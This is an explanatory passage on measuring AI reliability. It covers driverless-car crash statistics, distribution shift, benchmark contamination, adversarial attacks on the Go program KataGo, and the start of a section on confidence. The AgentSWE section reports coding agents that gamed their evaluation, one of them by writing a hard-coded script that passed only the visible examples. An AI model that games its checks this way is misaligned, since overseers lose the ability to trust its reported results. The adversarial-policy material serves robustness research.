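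Importance sampling requires knowing precisely how likely each input is. Wu and Hilton knew this because they had constructed the input distributions themselves, but no one knows it for the requests an airline receives. The search can also miss a whole class of failing inputs, which makes the estimate too low without any sign of the error. Both methods seem most useful for showing that a failure is more likely than a test with no failures suggested, and they provide weaker evidence that a system is safe.

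### How many miles would a driverless car need?

Driverless cars have by now produced a record long enough to compare with these calculations. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as people. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Applying the rule of three, with 3.0 for the logarithm,

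3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars' rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Measuring the rate takes far longer than bounding it. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the relative random error in a count falls only as the square root of the count grows. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not settle the question before the cars went into service.

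Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. It doesn't yet report a separate death rate because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would be involved in only about three deaths over that distance. By chance, a fleet as safe as human drivers could have one death while a fleet twice as safe had two.

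Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. The table's expected figures are for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published reductions.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any airbag deployed | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
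| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Injury, at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The first row is based on about three crashes, so even if the human figure is right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The reduction also varies widely by kind of crash. Waymo's cars have nearly eliminated injuries from intersection crashes but have only halved those from front-to-rear collisions, which now make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and even a well-driven car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

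Comparing the two kinds of driver fairly is difficult. Waymo has to report even minor contact to the federal government, while people never report many of their crashes to the police. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury rate upward, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, but it leaves the human rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries unadjusted. It also weights the human figures by where its cars drive, but it can't match the time of day. The comparison leaves out motorways, and its cities get little or no snow. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

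Some of the supporting evidence comes from outside Waymo's own web page. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) presents Waymo's method and an earlier comparison, which covers 56.7 million miles and separates crashes into eleven types. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over about 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

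The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, made its own comparison. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers counted 64 Waymo crashes over about 50 million driverless miles that they judged serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. This 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82% for injuries, but it covers a wider range of crashes, including minor ones.

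In all of these comparisons, Waymo's cars crash much less than the average driver on the streets where they operate. For deaths, Waymo has had to rely on indirect evidence. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The value of this evidence depends on how faithful the simulation is, as Littlewood and Strigini warned of simulated tests in general.

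### Failures that a low crash rate doesn't reveal

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 similar cases since the start of the school year. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles, which meant updating their software. The district said it had recorded more violations after Waymo's November update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

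None of these cars hit a child, so Waymo's crash rates don't include any of the violations. Even if one had, it would have added a single crash to a record of hundreds of millions of miles. The 19 violations are still more worrying than 19 unrelated mistakes by human drivers passing a bus, because the Waymo cars all ran the same software and were liable to repeat the error wherever the same situation arose. That situation arises twice a day outside schools, where children are present.

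Two earlier crashes in Phoenix show the same thing on a smaller scale. In December 2023 a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, because the software wrongly predicted where the truck would go. A few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same truck. Two such collisions within minutes would be extremely unlikely if crashes were independent, as the usual formula for confidence intervals assumes, but the second is hardly surprising when both cars run the same software. Waymo changed the software and recalled 444 vehicles.

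A change in the surroundings can also affect many cars at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. According to Waymo, its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked a remote worker for confirmation. This procedure worked well for one broken light, but when hundreds went out together, the company said, the cars sent more requests than the staff could answer promptly.

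The best-known accident of this kind involved Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The software then mistook the collision for a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had published figures that year showing that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, partly because the state said Cruise had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024.

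Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible on average. It was disastrous in a situation the designers hadn't planned for, and any other Cruise car in the same position could have done the same. A human driver might also have missed someone under the car, but one person's mistake wouldn't have been a reason to take every other driver off the road.

If Waymo's estimates are right, even with these cases its cars were involved in about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, and a city that banned them because of the school bus cases would probably have had more people hurt. But when a thousand cars share a fault, the failures come in groups, like the wrong refunds from agent D's misread rule, and the next group may be much larger or more harmful than any on record. An operator facing this risk needs a way to notice a pattern after the first few cases, and the authority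 and means to stop the fleet.

Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers because one update can correct a fault in every car, though the first correction may not be enough, as the bus case shows. An update also changes the system that produced the safety record. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions, because dividing them would leave too few for each, and checks each new version against separate acceptance criteria before release. At five million miles a week, a new version would need more than a year to drive Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then. Trust in the current version therefore depends partly on how closely it resembles earlier ones, and, as Littlewood and Strigini noted, engineers have no agreed way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

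## What happens when the inputs differ from those a system was tested on?

The failure rates in the previous section apply only to inputs like those in the test. When inputs change, accuracy usually falls, sometimes by a few points and sometimes to the level of guessing. Measuring the drop is easier than explaining it.

### Why models that tie on a test can differ outside it

Training rewards any feature that helps a model predict the right answers in the training data. Suppose an airline trains a model to judge refund claims, using past claims, half of which were valid. Two clues each match the right decision 95% of the time. One is whether the flight database lists the flight as cancelled. The other is whether the customer attached a document, which is predictive because the airline used to email passengers on cancelled flights a notice to attach to their claims. If the two clues err independently,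 using both is no better than using one, because there is no way to tell which is right when they disagree.

Then the airline brings in a new form that requires an attachment with every claim.

| | Model that uses the database | Model that uses the attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on past claims kept for testing | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy after the new form | 95% | 50% |

The attachment model now approves everything and is right only about the valid half. The scores on past claims gave no hint of this.

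In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule a shortcut if it works on data like the training data but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their positions. It could also have told the training pictures apart by shape or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended rule.

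Judging birds by the background, as in the Waterbirds photographs, is also a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe another in a pneumonia detector, which had learned to identify the hospital that took an X-ray, for example from a metal token on the scan. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, so identifying the hospital gave fairly good predictions, but the detector did badly on scans from new hospitals.

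If the attachment had matched 97% of past decisions, training would have favoured it, and every team using that data would probably have got the same defect. When the clues match past decisions equally well, an accident of training can decide which one the model uses. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this second situation underspecification, meaning that many different models would do equally well on the test and the training procedure returns an arbitrary one of them.

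Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones. A larger model with much more training data was more accurate on both, but its copies also varied far more on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones.

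Ten copies of a medical model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina gave similar results on the standard test, but their results varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from training. Retraining a model with the same data and code can therefore change how it behaves at a new clinic without changing its test score.

### Re-testing image classifiers

A fall in accuracy on new inputs can have causes other than a shortcut. The new test may be harder, which researchers can check by giving both tests to people. The old score may also have been too high, because the model had seen the answers or its developers had tuned it to that test's questions. Researchers can check for this by testing the model on fresh questions of equal difficulty. If neither explains the fall, the model's skill doesn't carry over to the new inputs.

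In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories. They took images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. The new sets contained 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

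The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new test, and each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Developers had been tuning models on the old test images for almost ten years, but if overfitting to those images had caused the lower scores, the latest models should have gained least on the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, although they couldn't rule out a form of overfitting that affects every model equally.

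They had a way to vary the difficulty. Paid workers looked at a grid of images and selected those that showed a given category, and the share of workers who selected an image measured how clearly it belonged. The researchers assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same pool, all correctly labelled:

| How the researchers chose the images | Average share of workers selecting them | Change in accuracy from the original test |
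|---|---|---|
| To match the original test images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images changed the average score by about 14 points, as much as the whole range of scores among nearly all the modern networks in the study.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers judged each new image, so the clarity scores were rough. A few unclear images got high scores by luck and entered the test set, which made the new images less clear than their scores suggested. After measuring again and correcting for this bias, they could attribute all but about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point fall on ImageNet to the harder images. CIFAR-10 may be different, because a small experiment by Recht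 and colleagues found that the new images hardest for the models were not noticeably harder for people.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built *ObjectNet* from photographs that deliberately differed from ImageNet's, whereas Recht and colleagues had tried to keep everything the same. They paid people to photograph household objects at home, with the background, rotation and camera angle chosen at random. The collection has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. On the shared categories, performance dropped by 40–45%. Newer models did better on both collections, but the gap remained large.

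ObjectNet's photographs were new, so the models can't have memorised them. The researchers put a one-pixel red border around each image so that others can search later training sets for leaked copies. It is less clear whether the test measured a failure to recognise objects at odd angles. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and its longer successor, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), point out that ImageNet photographs usually show a single object close up, while ObjectNet scenes often contain several. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from clutter. That would still be a practical weakness, because people's homes are cluttered, but training on more pictures of objects at odd angles wouldn't fix it.

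*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gathers ten datasets in which the change in inputs comes from real applications. In some, the test inputs come from a source absent in training, such as tissue slides from another hospital or wildlife photographs from another camera. In others, the source was present in training, and performance is measured separately for each group. For example, a model that classifies land use from satellite images was correct on 55.3% of images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa. Models trained with standard methods lost substantial accuracy on all ten datasets, and methods designed to prevent such losses did not close the gap.

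Koh and colleagues chose these datasets because accuracy falls when the inputs change, so WILDS can't show how often such changes lower accuracy. They also list changes that made little difference, including some between product categories when models judged whether reviews were positive, and some between locations when models recognised objects on the road. The satellite comparison alone doesn't show why the model does worse in Africa, where land use might be harder to recognise from above. One way to check would be to train a second model mainly on African images and test it there.

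### Accuracy on the line

Despite these falls, a model that scores higher on ordinary test data tends to score higher on changed data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on the two kinds of data. On a suitable scale, the points lay close to a straight line. On the re-collected ImageNet test, the ordinary score accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the new score. On satellite images from later years, with accuracy measured in the worst region, the figure was 98.4%.

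Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which label an image by its similarity to stored examples, lay on the same CIFAR-10 line as modern networks. Increasing model size, training data or training time moved a model along the line but not off it. This is the best evidence that raising average accuracy also improves robustness. Results on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark of coding agents, show a similar tendency. Smaller models do moderately well on some software projects and fail almost completely on others, while the top models perform more consistently across projects.

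The scale that straightens the line is the probit, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple case where each input is a signal pointing to the right answer plus random noise. The change of inputs multiplies the signal by α and the noise by γ, and also pushes every input in one random direction. For a model that draws a straight boundary between two classes,

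Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

The random push has almost no effect because the inputs have so many dimensions that a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one direction the model uses.

Suppose the signal falls to 70% of its original strength and the noise stays the same. A model with 84.1% accuracy falls to Φ(0.7) = 75.8%, and a model with 97.7% falls to Φ(1.4) = 91.9%. The better model loses fewer percentage points, but its error rate grows about 3.5 times, from 2.3% to 8.1%, while the weaker model's grows only 1.5 times. The CIFAR-10 results of Recht and colleagues show the same pattern. On new test images, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while an older method's less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The best model still failed less often on the new images, but its error rate on the old images underestimated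 the new rate by a larger factor.

The line has several known exceptions:

- **A new hospital.** Among models that detected tumours in tissue slides with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95%. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.
- **Random noise.** When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary score accounted for only 44% of the variation. With noise that had the same statistical structure as the images, it accounted for 93%, as their theory would suggest.
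- **Training on other data.** Wildlife models that had first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those that had not. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet models that had never trained on its images lost less accuracy between the old and new tests than the usual line predicts.
- **An adversary.** The theory assumes that the direction of the change doesn't depend on the model. Someone who knows the model can choose the direction that harms it most.

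Sometimes the line even slopes downwards. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases where models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on changed data. The same would happen at the airline if the attachment matched 97% of past decisions. Models that relied on it more would score higher on the test but make worse decisions after the new form, so a team that chose the model with the best test score would choose the wrong one.

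The line describes models whose ordinary accuracies are far apart, so it is also of little help in choosing between models that score about the same. The 50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained had almost identical ordinary accuracy and differed mainly on corrupted images. A buyer can reasonably expect an 85% model to be more accurate on new photographs than a 75% model, but has to test two 76% models on the new photographs to choose between them.

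Testing a model on artificially altered images is a poor substitute for testing it on new photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They found that models robust to artificial changes, such as added noise or simulated weather, were often little or no more robust to the natural differences between one collection of photographs and another.

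### Altered problems, leaked answers and faulty tests

Language models train on so much text that it is hard to know which inputs are new to them. If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the web, a model may have seen them in training, a problem known as contamination. In IBM Research's *IBM's software engineering agent tops the Multi-SWE-bench leaderboard for Java*, the researcher Hirzel sees "mounting evidence" that the latest models have trained on data from the main Python benchmark for fixing software issues. This is one expert's judgement, and it doesn't show how many points the models gained from that data.

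Altering the questions is one way to check whether a model has memorised the answers. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned school maths problems into templates, so that the names and numbers could change while the reasoning stayed the same. A model that had memorised answers instead of learning the method should do worse on the new versions. The language models of the time lost accuracy when the numbers changed. They lost much more when the problem included a sentence that looked relevant but did not affect the answer, such as a remark in a counting problem that some of the fruit was small.

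The two results need different explanations. New numbers are a fair test for memorised answers only if they don't make the arithmetic harder. The extra sentence makes the problem harder, and a model could be misled by it without having memorised anything. Testing schoolchildren on the same versions would show how much of the drop in scores is specific to the models. The results date from 2024, so they can't show how often current models make these mistakes.

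A faulty test can make an agent seem unable to carry a skill over to new inputs. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks check an agent's repair with tests taken from the original programmer's fix. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models to look for tests that require details the task never mentions, which a correct repair can fail. On tasks that people had already audited, the models flagged 89% of those with such tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro.

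The 30 best entries on SWE-bench Verified solved 88% of the unflagged tasks but only 31% of the flagged ones. When Aggarwal and Hu relaxed the tests, 61% of 2,186 failed repairs to flagged tasks passed, so overly strict tests caused most of these failures. The successes on flagged tasks are also hard to interpret, because an agent that supplies an unstated detail may have worked it out from the surrounding code, guessed it or remembered the original fix.

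### Agents built from two examples

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific papers or answering questions about a database. In ten of the tasks, the builder started from an empty folder, with a written requirement and two example cases. It could test its agent on the examples up to ten times and read feedback. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six unseen cases, and a language model graded the results from 0 to 100. Five builders, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each produced one agent per task, for a total of 50. Eleven of these agents scored at least 90 on the examples at the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

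Scores fell partly because the unseen cases were designed to test parts of the requirement that the examples left out. In the translation task, one example was a four-page note to translate into Chinese, while one unseen case was a two-column paper to translate into Japanese, with a paragraph that continued onto the next page. The written requirement covered both, so a score of 90 on the examples did not mean that 90% of the job was done.

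At least one builder, Qwen3.6, wrote an agent that could handle only the two examples. Its database analyst was a 2,073-line script that never called a language model. The script searched each request for phrases from the examples and ran queries written for those examples. It scored 96 on the examples and zero on the unseen cases. In five of the unseen cases, it quit within about a hundredth of a second with the message "Unknown case type".

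Across the 50 builds, 58% of the recorded runs on unseen cases scored zero because they crashed, ran out of time or produced nothing usable. Common causes were misreading the input and trying to install software where the rules forbade it. A crash is a failure for the user, but it is little evidence of whether the agent's method would have worked on the new case. Wang and colleagues don't say how much of the fall each cause accounts for, so the figure of 9.9 doesn't measure how badly a skill carries over.

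The study makes a cleaner comparison in five tasks where the builder had to improve a working agent. The researchers drew the examples and the unseen cases for these tasks from the same pool, so neither set should be systematically harder. Over 25 builds, the chosen version gained an average of 13.1 points on the examples and 1.8 on the unseen cases. In 14 of the builds, the builder had tailored the agent to the examples. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working on an office assistant, wrote instructions for the kinds of task it could see and used keywords to choose among them. This raised the score by 59.4 points on the examples but lowered it by 15.1 on the unseen cases.

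Luck also explains part of this difference. Each build compared up to five versions on as few as ten examples and kept the best one. In 19 of the 25 builds, that version solved at most one more example than the runner-up. A version chosen this way will tend to have been lucky on those examples, so some of the 13.1 points did not reflect a real improvement.

More information helped only up to a point. On two of the tasks that started from an empty folder, providing two examples instead of none raised the average score on unseen cases by about 30 points, but four examples were no better than two. In separate tasks that involved adding features to existing software, DeepSeek-V4-Pro received feedback about a specific broken requirement in eight of ten builds. The final versions of all eight still broke that requirement on unseen cases.

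The study compares AI builders only with one another, so it doesn't show how much a human programmer working from the same two examples would have lost. It also doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. The loss also varied widely between agents. When Wang and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rebuild the ten agents with more time for each case, its document-answering agent scored 98.8 on the examples and 81.2 on the unseen cases, while its theorem prover fell from 100 to 16.7.

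## Can a system that beats the best humans still lose to a weak opponent?

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, lost 97% of its games to an opponent that a novice can beat. The opponent's only purpose was to make KataGo lose, whereas nobody chose the new inputs in the distribution shift examples above to harm a particular model. Go is a good game for studying such failures because KataGo is clearly strong on average and the rules determine who won.

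### How KataGo became superhuman

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 361 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a board position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win. Before moving, the program uses these estimates to search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Training adjusts the network's estimates to agree with the results of the search and of the finished games. After 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, KataGo had overtaken another program,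 ELF OpenGo. An earlier version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked a later version trained on more than 56 million games. They estimate that without search it plays like a weak professional, and that with more than 128 search visits it plays better than any human. With 512 visits, it is more than 600 Elo points above the top human player, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 97% of games.

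### Training an opponent to beat one program

The attacker was a much smaller network that started from random settings and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network rather than its own to predict KataGo's replies. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

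The first attacker exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass one move too early, while KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning was above 99.5%. The researchers added a rule against early passing, and this attacker then lost every game. They trained a second attacker against the corrected program, using no more than about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. It won without the passing trick, and it also beat the original KataGo:

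| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. More search helps, but the two highest settings had only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

The attacker is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it was ranked as a novice. It makes poor moves from the start, and they work only if the opponent falls into one particular trap. It was at a disadvantage against people because it predicted their replies as if they were KataGo. But it also did badly against some other versions of KataGo, so Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped it much.

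### What goes wrong on the board

The attacker places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. With enemy stones both inside and outside, the ring can run out of liberties, and the attacker captures the whole ring at once.

A person can escape easily, usually by capturing the small group inside before the ring is in danger. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The attacker began the trap at move 20 and started surrounding the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

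KataGo's developer suspects that the network counts the same liberties more than once. Information spreads through the network from each point to its neighbours, so on a ring it can travel all the way round. The network would then count far more liberties than the ring has. When researchers broke a ring by changing the colour of one or two stones, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, although the score and the best moves hardly did. This shows that the ring shape matters, but not that double counting is the reason.

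Search can correct the mistake if it looks far enough ahead. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made a losing move with 1,600. But when an attacker was trained against deeper search, the capture came about eight moves after the decisive mistake instead of six, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see it. In five positions from games KataGo had played with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

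People can use the same trap. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. The Financial Times describes Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was the strongest available on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat another leading program, Leela Zero, and other players have since used the trap against several more, so the weakness is not specific to one copy of KataGo.

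### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with rings as the starting point for about 0.08% of its practice games. By May 2023, the old attacker could no longer beat KataGo when it used a moderate amount of search. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first was more of this practice on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Every repaired program still played at least as well as top humans when given enough search. The researchers trained a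 new attacker against each:

| Program attacked | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97% | – | 10% |
| Ring practice until May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| Ring practice until December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Ring practice until May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
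| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

Practice worked well against attacks KataGo had already met. The December 2023 version lost 65% of games to a new ring attack at 4,096 visits. It lost 91% at 512 visits to an attack without a ring, in which KataGo gave away two stones and the rules then forbade it to capture one back. After its developer added both attacks to the practice positions, these rates fell to 3% and 0%. Another attacker then found a larger ring that worked. People who know how to escape one ring can escape any ring, but KataGo's training on some ring shapes did not reliably carry over to others.

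The nine rounds gave partial protection. Two attackers trained separately against the final program won 81% and 91% of games when it used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. The last attacker in the series still won 42% at 65,536 visits, so more search did not make the program safe. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

The transformer result is harder to compare because its attacker had far more training than the program it attacked. But the original attacker, which had never played the transformer before, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. This is remarkable for a program that loses to novices, and suggests that the convolutional design is not the main cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program that plays only against itself may rarely encounter positions that expose its mistake.

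The transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it grew stronger during training. For image classifiers, by contrast, higher ordinary accuracy usually comes with higher accuracy on changed inputs.

These results don't show how vulnerable KataGo is now, because Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that its developer began releasing in May 2024. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists KataGo's exploitability among the imperfections of programs trained this way, but it cites earlier attacks as evidence.

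### Are chosen errors just ordinary errors?

Similar attacks work on image classifiers. An attacker can often cause an error by changing an image so slightly that a person would not notice. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that these are the same errors that classifiers make on images with random noise, and that the attacker finds the one nearest to the original image.

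Their argument starts with a classifier that has a straight boundary between right and wrong answers. If it misclassifies a share μ of noisy copies of an image, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

*d* = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit scale used earlier for accuracy on the line. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Noise with σ = 0.1 on each number moves the image a total distance of about 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54. If 1% of the noisy copies cause errors, the nearest error is only 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away, about 24 times closer. As with the random push in the previous section, very little of the noise points in the one direction that matters, but an attacker can put the whole change into it.

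Real networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicted their nearest errors fairly well. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. If the formula holds, removing nearby errors requires extremely low error rates in noise. To double the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.46, the error rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

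The opposing view is that failures on worst-case inputs are poor evidence about ordinary use, because those inputs are so unlike the ones a system normally meets. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) provides some support for this view. On a controlled image task, the network's ordinary errors were mostly close calls that people would also find hard, while an attacker could cause obvious mistakes almost anywhere. Restricting the attacker to images the task could actually produce removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and most of those that remained looked like ordinary errors.

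The Go results fit neither view completely. How often KataGo loses to the trap depends on how often a dangerous ring arises and how often KataGo misjudges it. Wang and colleagues call rings very uncommon in normal play but give no rate. If a dangerous ring arose in one ordinary game in 10,000 and KataGo lost every such game, its win rate would fall by only a hundredth of a percentage point. But an attacker who could produce such a ring in every game would win every time against the same system.

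In this sense, as the first view holds, the attacker has chosen an ordinary error and made it common. But random testing would probably not have revealed it. Wang and colleagues also tried crude opponents, such as one that played random moves near the edge of the board. This opponent won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, but none of the crude opponents did well once KataGo used even four visits. The formula for images works because random noise sometimes crosses the same boundary an attacker would aim for, but building a ring takes dozens of coordinated moves, which random play is very unlikely to produce.

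The second view explains why KataGo was so useful despite the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the trap before. The weakness still does little harm to someone who uses KataGo to analyse normal games. But the trap needs only legal moves, and a person can learn it, so it could come up in a real game. How often it does depends on who is playing and whether they know about it.

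The same would be true of an airline's refund agent. Suppose a certain wording makes it approve invalid claims, and customers use this wording by accident once in a million requests. The airline's average losses would correctly show that the fault costs almost nothing. If a customer then posted the wording online, the airline could lose a great deal within a day, and it could not have predicted this from its past average.

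## Do AI systems know when they are likely to be wrong?

The Go program KataGo often put its chance of winning at 99% one move before it lost a ring of stones. A hidden weakness does less harm if a system's confidence drops on the inputs it gets wrong, because a person can then take over. Current language models tend to state higher confidence when they are right than when they are wrong, but their confidence is often too high on hard questions and less reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

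### How to score confidence

Suppose an airline tries two models on the same 1,000 refund claims and has each give a confidence level with every decision. Each model decides 800 claims correctly. Model E gives a confidence of 80% every time. Model F gives 99% on 500 claims and gets all of them right. It gives 60% on the other 500 and gets 300 of them right.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
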